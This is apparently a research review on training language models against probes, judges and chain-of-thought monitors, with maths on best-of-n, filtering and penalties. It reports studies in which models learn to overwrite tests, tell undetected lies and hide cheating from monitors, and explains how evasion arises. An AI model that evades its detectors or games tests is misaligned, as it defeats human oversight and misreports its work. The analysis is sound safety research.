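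Evidence from language models also suggests that gradients are less useful for optimizing text than images. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested gradient, reinforcement learning and search methods against language model defences. They judged gradient methods still unreliable and generally recommended methods that work directly on text. Unlike text, activations are continuous. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that optimization with gradients fooled probes more fully than gradient-free search over text, although the gradient method could also use inputs that correspond to no real text.

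The two findings are compatible if gradients help mainly where the search can make small changes. This also fits the argument from the two terms of the gradient, since a model has to find new wording by sampling it even when the score is attached. The factor of 4,096 is therefore a poor estimate of how much easier an attached score makes text evasion.

Image attacks also give a poor estimate for activation evasion. The random-direction method of Ilyas and colleagues uses the same identity as policy gradient, ∇p = p · ∇log p, but it varies the pixels, so differences in score reveal the effect of changing them. Policy gradient varies only the text, so drawing more samples never supplies the gradient term for the effect of changing activations.

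This depends on the training algorithm as well as on the detached score. A zeroth-order algorithm could make small random changes to the model's weights and compare the resulting scores. If the probe scored the current model, the score differences would reflect changes in both text and activations, so the algorithm would estimate both terms of the gradient without backpropagating through the probe. Zhang and colleagues note growing interest in zeroth-order methods for large-scale learning, where backpropagation can take too much memory. One finite-difference gradient for a model with 4 billion weights would take about 4 billion queries, so whether such training could produce much activation evasion would depend on how few directions mattered.

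The second difference is that reinforcement learning can learn from an all-or-nothing verdict. Such a verdict has no slope for a single image, but reinforcement learning averages the penalty over many sampled answers, and that average changes smoothly as some answers become more likely. The verdicts guide training only when they differ between answers to the same problem. If a detector catches each cheating answer with 99% probability, independently of the others, there is an 85% chance that it flags all 16 in a group. All 16 then lose the same number of points, so the verdicts do not favour any of them. A penalty proportional to the detector's score would usually still rank them.

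Hiding the score protects a weaker detector much less. If the detector catches about half the cheating, as the ordinary probe did in Wong and colleagues' coding task, nearly every such group contains both flagged and unflagged answers. Rounding the score to a verdict will therefore probably delay text evasion most when the detector is good.

The third difference is that training changes a model's weights, whereas an image search changes one input. Ilyas and colleagues had to start a new search for each photograph. A model that learns an evasion can use it on many later prompts, so the work of finding it is spread over all of them. A coding run in Wong and colleagues' study produced 102,400 outputs, enough for only about nine image searches at the median number of queries needed when the search can see scores. Yet most of their runs with the ordinary probe ended in widespread cheating.

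In other ways the model's task is harder. It can query the detector only on text that it is likely to write. That text must also earn the task reward, and the same way of writing must work across different problems, whereas an image search can exploit an error specific to a single photograph. Query counts from image searches therefore cannot be converted into training steps for a model, and how long a model takes to sample an evasion depends more on its output probabilities than on the number of dimensions.

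The image researchers could also change their method when a search failed. Athalye and colleagues worked out why and built a better search, and Carlini and Wagner rewrote their loss function. A policy gradient algorithm repeats the same kind of update and doesn't look for a substitute for the missing gradient. Defences that hid their gradients still collapsed, which is good reason to expect that a detector's mistakes remain after its score is detached, and that sampling can find some of them in text. It is much weaker evidence that training on detached scores will find the evasions that exist only in activations.

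## Whether filtering and best-of-n press less hard than a reward

Sampling can find some of a detector's mistakes even without gradients, so it matters how strongly a developer selects for outputs that score well. Filtering and best-of-n seem gentler than a reward because they only discard or choose among outputs from an unchanged model. The KL divergence from the original model measures how gentle a single round of selection is. That divergence can grow quickly once the developer trains on the selected outputs and selects again.

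### The limits of a single selection

Rank every output the model could write for a prompt by its detector score, and let u be the share of the model's outputs that score no better than a given one. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1. The best of n draws has the probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the selected outputs. The average of ln u over those outputs is −1/n, which gives

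KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the KL divergence is 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Selection makes the best-scoring output 16 times as common and an output of median rank 2,048 times rarer.

Best-of-n can make no output more than n times as common, which protects against rare evasions. MacDermott's argument for rejecting whole models relies on a similar limit. The last column below shows the worst case, in which an evasion that starts at 1 in 10,000 outputs scores better than anything else the model writes.

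| Draws (n) | KL from the original model | Selected outputs that contain the evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 0.02% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 0.16% |
| 256 | 4.55 nats | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 9.5% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 99.8% |

A reward can increase evasion more than best-of-n does for the same KL. In the earlier example of a KL-penalized reward, an undetected cheating output earned 1 point more than everything else, and training raised it from 1 in 10,000 to 69% of outputs. That shift takes about 5.7 nats. Best-of-1,000 takes slightly more and raises it only to 9.5%, because most of its KL comes from choosing among ordinary outputs, whereas the reward in the example distinguishes only the evasion from the rest.

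In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula for the KL divergence, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the model is very unlikely to write the same output twice, as with long answers that all get different scores. It can be far too high for a detector that returns only verdicts. In one of their examples, a model gives two outputs equally often and the score prefers one of them, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), however large n is.

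The same reasoning applies to any detector that only passes or flags outputs. If it passes a fraction a of the model's outputs, selection cannot move the model further than ln(1/a) nats, because all passing outputs get the same verdict. For a detector that passes 80% of outputs, the limit is 0.22 nats. Hiding the scores therefore weakens best-of-n considerably, unless the detector flags nearly everything.

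These limits hold while the weights stay fixed, but developers sometimes train on the selected outputs, as Meta did with Llama 2. If a model learned to reproduce its best-of-16 outputs exactly, taking the best of 16 new outputs would be equivalent to taking the best of 256 from the original model. Seven rounds would be equivalent to taking the best of 268 million, at a KL divergence of about 18 nats. Real training copies less exactly and the detector's scores may drift, but repeated rounds of mild selection can still add up to a strong one.

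### Overoptimizing a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of what happens as selection gets stronger. It studied reward models, which predict human preferences, rather than detectors of bad behaviour. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

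With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger α means that optimization helps more at first, and a larger β means that the proxy's errors outweigh that benefit sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

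Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach its peak gold score and to go past it, but Gao and colleagues warn against concluding that it is safer. Training can change a model in many ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score, and those changes add to the KL without adding to the optimization. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning initially gained less gold score for each increase in proxy score, but it peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n.

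The comparison suggests that best-of-n applies less pressure mainly because developers stop sooner. The KL of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, so each extra nat requires multiplying the number of draws by almost three. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. In their experiments, adding a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL, though they suspected that this depended on their training settings.

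Later theoretical work also finds the two methods similar. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reviews results showing that best-of-n becomes equivalent to KL-constrained reinforcement learning in the limit, and that it provably overoptimizes a flawed reward when n is large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) treats it as established that quality rises and then falls as n grows, and proposes more pessimistic selection. These results concern which texts a model produces, not changes in its activations.

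Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much the amount of training data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a proxy learns from M comparisons between answers. If p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt and K is the KL budget, then the average gain in true reward is at most

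σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

For best-of-16, the KL term limits the gain to 1.92σ. This limit is fairly tight, since choosing the best of 16 with perfect knowledge of the true rewards would give about 1.77σ. The data term reflects that, beyond a certain point, more optimization cannot help because the comparisons don't contain enough information to choose better. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats, the same amount that ten times as many draws would use.

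Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n and for a method that shifts the model's probabilities towards high scores. A developer with few labelled examples of bad behaviour should therefore select less strongly. But the theory assumes the labels contain at most random errors. If the people or models that label the data consistently miss one kind of lie, more labels will not correct the detector's mistake.

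### Filtering before each round of training

A filter that returns only verdicts puts little pressure on a model to evade it by itself, but the bad outputs it misses can become more common when the task rewards bad behaviour. Suppose a model writes 10,000 outputs, 2,000 of them bad, and the detector catches 95% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Dropping everything it flags leaves 7,920 good outputs and the 100 bad ones it missed, which reduces the share of bad outputs from 20% to 1.25%.

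Now suppose the developer trains the model on the survivors, collects new outputs, filters them and repeats. In each round, selection on the task keeps bad outputs at twice the rate of good ones. The detector always misses the kind of bad output that remains, and it wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. The ratio of bad to good outputs then grows by a factor of 2/0.99, or about 2.02, per round.

| Rounds of training | Bad outputs among the survivors |
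|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25% |
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 9.4% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 6 | 46% |
| 7 | 63% |

The task causes nearly all of this growth. If it favoured neither kind of output, seven rounds of filtering would leave the bad share at 1.3%. The detector's figures would look reassuring throughout. It flags 19.8% of the original outputs but fewer than 1% by the last round, and those are all good. Its recall on the model's outputs falls from 95% to zero, even though the detector hasn't changed and the model still represents any given text the same way.

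The final mix is about 2.3 nats from the original model, not much further than best-of-16, and the first filter accounts for about 0.2 of that. A KL limit chosen to keep a model close to its starting point could easily allow this change. The example pessimistically assumes that the model copies the undetected kind of bad output and never returns to the detectable kinds. If learning one kind also made the others more common, the filter would keep removing those, and the detector would raise more alarms.

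*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case that resembles the example. The researchers asked OpenAI's o4-mini to solve about 16,000 number puzzles by editing a Python file, and a second file tested the answer. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it occasionally cheated, for instance by changing the test so that any answer passed. The researchers followed the common practice of keeping every attempt that passed. This left 15,599 attempts, about 1.2% of which involved cheating.

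They trained smaller models on these attempts and then used reinforcement learning on new puzzles, rewarding whatever passed the test. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. After training on the filtered attempts, they still hardly cheated at first, but reinforcement learning then raised their cheating rates to peaks of 80% to 90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles, almost always by overriding the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number instead. The models trained on the filtered attempts therefore seem to have learned a particular way to cheat as well as a tendency to do so.

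Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated despite the same training, and the cheating rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. When Khalifa and colleagues fixed the dataset at 2,000 attempts and varied the share that cheated, the three small models they tested began to cheat later when that share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. A stricter filter might therefore have delayed cheating. The experiment's filter was also weaker than a separate detector would be, because it used the same test that the cheating was meant to fool.

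Even a filter that removes every bad output may leave traces of the behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues found that training on perfectly labelled outcomes could still increase reward hacking, even when the training and test problems came from the same distribution. According to a follow-up analysis in the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the reasoning in the training data mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. A filter that judges only the final answer would keep such reasoning.

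### Penalizing or dropping flagged answers

Wong and colleagues used the same detectors for filtering and for a reward in their coding task, which allows a closer comparison of the two. In screening, the filtering method, they excluded flagged answers from the group average and the policy gradient but still applied the KL penalty to them. They compared this with an all-or-nothing penalty and with a penalty proportional to the detector's score. They also varied the penalty's size and the detector's threshold.

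To measure how much signal each version gave, they divided the average penalty by the average of the other rewards over the first 20 steps, before cheating emerged. Settings with more signal had fewer runs that ended in cheating or useless answers (correlation −0.65). The link between more signal and more representation drift was weaker (−0.24). The first correlation is across settings, each averaged over several runs, while the second seems to be across single runs, which vary more. The gap between them may therefore exaggerate how much more reliable the benefit of more signal is than the harm.

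A weak penalty can fail even without detector evasion. Before any penalty, a cheating answer was worth 3.5 points and an honest attempt about 1.55. With the ordinary probe's recall of 51% and false positive rate of about 10%, cheating answers and honest attempts would earn the following on average after the penalty.

| Penalty for a flagged answer | Cheating answer | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
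| 1.5 points | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 points (standard) | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 6 points | 0.4 | 0.95 |

With the standard penalty, cheating earns more reward than honest work even if the model never learns which cheating answers the probe misses. Only the largest penalty makes honest work earn more. This fits what Wong and colleagues observed with small penalties and high thresholds, where models learned to cheat despite the penalty, without first evading the detector. The failure of many runs with the ordinary probe is therefore not, by itself, evidence of evasion.

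When the researchers doubled the weight of the proportional penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. A proportional penalty reduces the reward for nearly every answer. At double weight, the average penalty was close to the whole reward for a correct solution, so lowering the detector's score became about as valuable as solving the problem.

Screening cannot make cheating unrewarding in this way, because a cheating answer that passes the filter still earns 3.5 points and training compares it only with other answers that passed. A better detector makes such answers rarer but no less rewarding. The standard penalty, by contrast, cuts the average reward for cheating to 0.65 points if the detector catches 95% of it. Random mistakes also average out under a penalty, as they did with the artificial detectors. Under screening, every cheating answer that passes reinforces cheating, even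 if the detector's mistake had nothing to do with the answer's text.

Early results pointed to this disadvantage. *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 blog post on the same coding task, compared equal numbers of screening and penalty runs. Cheating broke out in four screening runs and one penalty run, but with only three runs per setting, the difference could easily be chance. In one of the screening runs, the probe eventually flagged more than half of the answers. This left few answers in each update, so the cheating answers it missed had a large influence, and cheating took over within a few steps.

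In the later study, cheating still broke out in four of ten runs, even though the labels were perfect and the filter removed every cheating answer. This happened because an answer counted as cheating only if it overwrote the tests and also failed the real ones. An answer that overwrote the tests but solved the problem passed the filter and earned the full reward, so training kept reinforcing the habit of overwriting tests. A penalty for cheating would have discouraged the habit indirectly, by making similar answers less likely.

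Screening did better on activations, since models that learned to cheat despite a probe did so through text evasion, without representation drift. This may be partly because the answers that survived screening had low scores. Screening also avoids training the model against flagged answers, which could lower the scores of similar text through shared weights. With judges, Wong and colleagues found no benefit from screening.

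Screening also tolerates false alarms better, because an innocent answer that the detector flags is discarded but not penalized. In the blog post, models trained with screening solved about 2 percentage points more problems than models trained with a penalty from an equally accurate detector. This tolerance let Wong and colleagues lower the probe's threshold in their medical task until it caught 75% of the bad answers in a test set, though it also flagged 48% of the others. Screening at this threshold, combined with easier questions, reduced agreement with patients' wrong suggestions by about 22 percentage points compared with training without a detector. Agreement fell to the level of models trained without the loophole, while correct answers fell by only about 1 point.

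The same approach worked poorly in the biography task. Lowering the threshold, using easier subjects and switching to filtering reduced invented facts only slightly, and further tests suggested that filtering did a little worse than a penalty would have. A more capable judge with a lower threshold almost eliminated invented facts. The probe missed about 70% of the cheating that emerged in training, and neither a penalty nor a filter could make up for that.

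### The same probe as a selector and as a reward

A Stanford course project appears to show a much larger difference between selection and reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on number puzzles, using an exact checker as the reward. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether its next answer would be correct. On new puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98.

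Using the probe to pick the best of 16 attempts raised the share of puzzles the model solved from 54.9% with one attempt to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 percentage points. A model three times as large gained 8.6 points.

The researchers then made the probe's score the only reward for 100 training steps. In a run that started from the model trained with the checker, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of correct answers in training fell from 57% to 32%. The two measures moved together for about 30 steps, then diverged. In a second run, which started from the model before its training with the checker, the share of puzzles the model solved with its first answer fell from 29% to 7%.

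The probe had learned to associate correct answers with a style of reasoning, which the researchers measured by counting seven features, including the phrases "step by step" and "let me". In the model trained with the checker, 15% of outputs had at least three of these features, and outputs with more of them were more often correct. After the second run, every output had at least three, but the number of features no longer predicted correctness. In best-of-16, the probe chose among outputs from the model it was fitted to, where the style still predicted correctness. Training on the reward removed the connection by making all the outputs use the style.

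Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer the less "gradient access" the model has to it. The phrase is misleading for a comparison between attached and detached scores, because they did not backpropagate through the probe. They used its score as a reward, computed on a copy of the model refreshed from the latest checkpoint each round. The failed runs therefore show what a detached score can do when it is the whole reward, but not whether an attached score would have been worse.

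The researchers also tested whether the reward had changed how the model used the probe's direction. Before this training, adding that direction to the activations affected accuracy about as much as adding a random one. After it, adding the probe's direction at one strength gave accuracy 8 percentage points higher than adding a random one. The test used only 97 partial outputs, so the gap is about eight answers and could be chance. This is at most weak evidence that the reward changed the model's use of those activations.

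Another experiment used selection during training. For each puzzle, the model wrote eight outputs and learned only from the four with the best probe scores. Accuracy was 1.5 points higher than in ordinary training, a difference too small to be reliable, and the model gave about half as many answers per output. But the exact checker still supplied the reward, so wrong answers received almost none even if they scored well on the probe. In the runs that collapsed, the probe alone determined the reward.

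Another version allows a fairer comparison because it included the probe in the reward and kept the checker. The researchers multiplied the two scores, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, whatever its probe score. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than in ordinary training, again within the range of chance, and the model did not collapse. With the checker in place, both selection and reward were safe in these short runs. The experiments therefore support keeping a true measure of success in the reward more than they support preferring selection.

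The project did not test a run where the probe alone selected the training outputs and every selected output counted equally. The arithmetic of repeated best-of-n suggests that such a run would also come to favour the style over correct answers, though perhaps more slowly. When Wehner and Fritz used a probe to choose preference pairs, the original probe kept working, but they made only one round of selections, from a fixed set of replies.

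## Whether the task leaves an honest way to earn reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy's model collapsed when the probe score was its whole reward, but not when it still needed correct answers to earn most of the reward. The outcome of training against a detector may therefore depend less on the route than on how else the model can earn reward. Evading the detector gains the model little if honest work easily earns the full reward, but when honest work usually fails, cheating that escapes the detector may be its best option.

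On this account, a penalty leads to honesty when honest work earns more reward than cheating does after the penalty, and when the model finds honest work more easily than it finds cheating that the detector misses.

### The balance between cheating and honest work

In the coding task of Wong and colleagues, successful cheating always passes the tests, while an honest attempt passes only if the program works. Let T be the points for passing, P the penalty for a flagged answer, and s the share of honest attempts that succeed. The detector flags a share r of cheating answers and a share f of honest ones. Leaving out the half point that both earn for code that compiles, the average rewards are

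cheating: T − r · P

honest attempt: s · T − f · P

Honest work therefore pays more when

(r − f) · P > (1 − s) · T

The left side is the extra penalty that cheating attracts, and the right side is the extra reward it collects from the tests.

For the simulated 90% accurate detector, Wong and colleagues give figures of 0.8 points for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. They include the half point in both figures and assume that 35% of honest attempts succeed, which was the success rate when cheating broke out. Because the standard penalty equals the reward for passing, the condition reduces to s > 1 − (r − f), which gives a break-even success rate for each detector.

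| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Honest work pays more above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 20% solved |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 60% solved |
| Ordinary probe | 51% | 10% | 59% solved |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 36% solved |

The model solved about 20% of the problems before training. With the 90% detector, cheating and honest work therefore earned about the same reward at first, and honest work earned more as the model improved. With the ordinary probe, cheating earned more from the start. With the judge, the two earned almost the same reward at a success rate of 35%, so even a small fall in the judge's recall would have made cheating the more rewarding option.

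These averages are taken across problems, but GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so the condition has to hold for each problem separately. On a problem that the model never solves, s is 0, and a penalty equal to T is enough only if the detector is perfect. Even with the 90% detector, cheating on such a problem earns 0.8 points, while an honest failure earns 0.2. *Steering RL Training*, the earlier blog post on this task, gives a similar rule: the average reward for cheating must fall below what most failed attempts earn. By the formula, that would take a penalty of 3.75 points with the 90% detector and about 7.2 with the ordinary probe. Penalties that large also risk making the model collapse into useless answers.

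### Random errors and exploitable errors

The formula treats recall as fixed, which is realistic only if the detector's errors are random. Suppose a real detector catches 95% of cheating answers that have no explanation but only 30% of those that have one, and that 90% of the cheating initially has no explanation. Its recall is 88.5%, close to the 90% detector's. But unexplained cheating earns 0.65 points on average, while explained cheating earns 2.6, more than twice as much as an honest attempt. Training therefore removes the first kind and reinforces the second, so recall falls towards 30%. If the same number of errors were random, both kinds would earn about 0.85 on average, and training would reinforce neither.

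This is why Wong and colleagues' artificial detectors, which made random errors, could match or beat real detectors that were equally accurate before training. The result is stronger for the 90% detector than for the 70% one. By the formula, cheating earns more reward than honest work under the 70% detector, so that detector should have failed often. It did at least as well as the ordinary probe, but most of the probe's runs ended in cheating.

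A comparison of two judges also suggests that a detector's average accuracy matters less than how easily a model can exploit its errors. Before training, Qwen3 235B and the more capable GLM 5.1 each caught 67% of the cheating and wrongly flagged about 4% of other answers. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained against Qwen solved 12.7%, and GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy during training. GLM 5.1's greater capability may not fully explain the difference, because letting the judges reason before scoring helped Qwen and hurt GLM 5.1.

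In *Steering RL Training*, however, a probe that was only about 80% accurate during training eliminated cheating in all three of its penalty runs, while one of the three runs with a simulated 90% detector ended in widespread cheating. The authors suggest that the probe was responding to precursors of cheating. For example, flagging a correct answer for overwriting the tests counted as an error, but would still have discouraged the habit that leads to cheating. Non-random errors can therefore help as well as harm, although three runs per setting are too few to rule out chance.

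### Easier problems

If the balance of rewards matters, making honest work more successful should reduce cheating even without a better detector. Wong and colleagues tested this with three sets of 992 problems. The model could initially solve 20%, 38% and 49% of them. With no detector, all ten runs on the hardest set ended in cheating, compared with six of ten on the easiest. Cheating began about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and models trained on that set solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems. Runs with a probe or judge penalty showed the same trends.

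Without a detector, cheating still pays at least as much as honest work on every problem, so the formula alone can't explain why some runs stayed honest. The way GRPO compares answers offers a likely reason. Wong and colleagues' version divides each answer's advantage over the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If a share h of the 16 answers passes the tests, whether honestly or by cheating, each passing answer gets an advantage of

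√((1 − h)/h)

When a cheating answer is the only one to pass, its advantage is 3.9. If three honest answers also pass, it falls to 1.7, and if seven do, to 1.0. Each of those honest answers receives the same reinforcement as the cheating one. The first cheating answers therefore have the most influence when the model can't solve the problem.

Another experiment partly supports this explanation. When Wong and colleagues gave partial credit for each test passed, the first 50 cheating answers received smaller advantages, and cheating took longer to become widespread after it first appeared. But the delay was not statistically significant, and the runs ended with about as much cheating as those without partial credit. Smaller advantages may only delay widespread cheating unless honest answers also improve enough to earn as much reward as cheating.

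A higher reward for honesty isn't enough if the model can rarely earn it. In the medical task, models learned to agree with patients even though a correct answer earned twice as much as agreeing with a wrong suggestion. Half of the suggestions were right, so a model that always agreed would earn about 0.75 points on average, out of a possible 1. Before training, the model answered only about 25% of the questions correctly, so trying to answer correctly earned much less than always agreeing. In the biography task, models that invented facts earned an average of 2.42 points under the flawed reward, while those trained with the best judge earned 1.64. Accurate detail would have earned more than either, but a 4-billion-parameter model probably didn't know enough facts to supply it.

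Developers can't always choose easier problems. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem on which every answer earns the same reward, and training is often meant to teach a model to solve problems it currently fails, where honest work earns the least reward.

### When an undetected lie always pays more

Cundy and Gleave studied a harder case for honesty, in which the model could answer every prompt truthfully but earned more for an undetected lie (2 points) than for the truth (1 point). A detected lie lost 1 point. If the detector's errors were random, lying would have earned 2 − 3r points on average, where r is the detector's recall, the share of lies it catches. The model should therefore have learned to be honest whenever recall exceeded one third.

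Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B, and their detector was a linear probe on the last token at its middle layer. They moved the probe's threshold to vary its recall and trained a separate model at each setting. With GRPO, the models became mostly honest only when recall was at least about 70%. Below that, they lied in more than 85% of their answers, nearly always in ways that the training detector missed. In one comparison, a model trained with 57% recall lied in 93% of its answers, and one trained with 95% recall lied in 8%.

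The gap between 33% and 70% fits the distinction between random and exploitable errors. The probe relied partly on wording, and the models learned evasive or partly true phrasings that it gave low scores. Many of these lies still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

It is less obvious why models trained with high recall stayed honest, since an undetected lie still earned the highest reward. Cundy and Gleave's explanation is that the reward model used in GRPO had to learn from labelled pairs which lies escaped detection, and a detector that catches 90% of lies leaves few examples to learn from. In one comparison, the policy became honest above about 60% recall with the standard reward model, but only above about 75% with a stronger one trained on exact rewards instead of noisy preferences. This can't be the whole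 explanation, though, because as recall fell from 88% to 70%, the stronger reward model's ability to recognize undetected lies rose only from about 35% to 55%, while the share of lies rose from about 25% to 90%.

Honesty in these runs therefore depended partly on the model not discovering something that would have earned more reward. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which could raise the recall a developer needs. However, their probes became more accurate as models grew, and they found no clear trend in lying across models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

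The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At about 68% recall, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the share of lies fell towards zero as β increased. At 91% recall, β made much less difference. This fits the earlier formula for a KL-penalized policy. The starting model rarely lied, so the penalty kept the trained model honest by keeping it close to the starting model. It wouldn't do this if the starting model were already dishonest. Wong and colleagues set β to 0.001, a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's default, which may be another reason why cheating spread so easily in their runs. The two studies scale their rewards and calculate the penalty differently, so their β values aren't directly comparable.

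Switching from GRPO to DPO made an equally large difference. GRPO is on-policy, meaning it trains on the model's own new answers, while DPO is off-policy. DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic levels of detector recall. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, the lie would have been labelled the better answer in about 23% of pairs, based on the rewards, and the DPO model lied in 15% of its answers. The model seems to have learned roughly how often lies were labelled better, but not which lies escape the detector. DPO's advantage comes from limited exploration, which usually also makes it less effective at improving a model on other tasks.

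False alarms can also remove the advantage of honesty. In Cundy and Gleave's main experiments, a simulated expert reviewed every flagged answer, so a truthful answer never lost reward. When they removed the expert and penalized every flagged answer, lying fell as the detector's recall rose to about 90%. It increased again at higher recall, because the lower detection thresholds flagged many truthful answers. These results are preliminary, and much of the increase came from one model.

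No gradient passed through the detector in any of these runs, yet the share of lies ranged from 8% to 93%. Differences between studies of attached and detached scores could therefore easily come from the detector's recall, the KL penalty or the amount of exploration, rather than from whether a gradient passes through the detector.

### Pressure on the chain of thought

A similar account may explain when training on a chain of thought is safe. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, in which Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide the reward into a term for the final output and a term for the chain of thought. Roughly, the terms are in conflict when the reasoning that helps the model earn one lowers the other. They are aligned when the same reasoning helps with both, and orthogonal when neither affects the other.

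Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that conflicting reward terms would make the reasoning less useful to monitors, orthogonal terms would have no effect, and aligned terms would make it more useful. They classified a set of tasks before training models on them. As predicted, conflicting terms made the reasoning harder to monitor. The models also struggled to optimize those terms, so a conflict doesn't guarantee that training will produce a successful evasion.

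The classification depends on the task as well as the penalty. Suppose a developer penalizes reasoning that plans to cheat. If cheating is the only way the model can pass the tests, the penalty conflicts with the reward for passing, and the model can pass and avoid the penalty only by cheating without revealing the plan in its reasoning. If the developer closes the loophole, planning to cheat no longer helps the model pass, and the conflict disappears. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that rewarding clear reasoning may be roughly orthogonal to most output rewards, which would make it a safer use of the chain of thought than penalizing signs of cheating.

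Evasion can also be easier than honesty when the monitor sees only part of what the agent does. Josh Levy, commenting on Baker and colleagues' experiments, pointed out that their monitor could read the agent's reasoning but not its code edits or other actions. The agent could keep cheating as before if it stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. Levy argued that if the monitor had seen the actions too, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places.

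*Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* describes an Anthropic experiment that supports the point about multiple monitors in a setting with no honest way to earn reward. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code without alerting a monitor. When only the code or only the reasoning was monitored, the model used its reasoning to succeed more often. When both were monitored, it could not do so without alerting the reasoning monitor. A task that rewards only bad behaviour therefore doesn't always produce evasion, because the model still has to find a way to evade detection.

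*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that the effects of supervising outputs can spill over into the reasoning, even when the reward has no term for the chain of thought. The DeepMind framework could therefore miss this kind of damage.

### How much of the disagreement this explains

Among the studies that used detached scores, evasion was more common where honest work paid less.

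| Study | What the model could do instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, puzzles | Solve the puzzle, which soon succeeded nearly every time | Honest solutions |
| Prasad and colleagues | Correct or retract an invented fact | Better repairs |
| Cundy and Gleave | Tell the truth, for half the reward of an undetected lie | Honesty or evasion, depending on the settings |
| Wong and colleagues, coding | Solve a problem, which succeeded 20% to 35% of the time | Mostly cheating with the ordinary probe |
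| Gupta and Jenner | Nothing, because only harmful answers earned the reward | Evasion |

This pattern could explain why one study of detached scores reports honest models and another reports evasion. It also fits the results in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, where a length penalty made hard-coding the most rewarding strategy, but strong detector and KL penalties still produced honest models. But the table is weak evidence of a cause because the studies also differ in their detectors, models and KL penalties, and Prasad and colleagues scored a frozen copy. Wong and colleagues' runs with easier problem sets are better evidence because little else changed between them.

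The balance of rewards explains much less about whether the detector still works after training. In Fel and colleagues' puzzles and in two of Ustaomeroglu and Qu's runs, models trained with an attached score almost never cheated, but the original detector still failed.

Having an honest way to earn reward didn't protect these detectors, because the activation term lowers their scores no matter how much reward honest work earns. Honest work can limit the damage only indirectly, by making penalized outputs rare, and any honest answers that the detector scores too high still push the activations toward lower scores. False alarms may do similar damage when the score is detached. In the run by Wong and colleagues where cheating never appeared, the probe's recall still fell.

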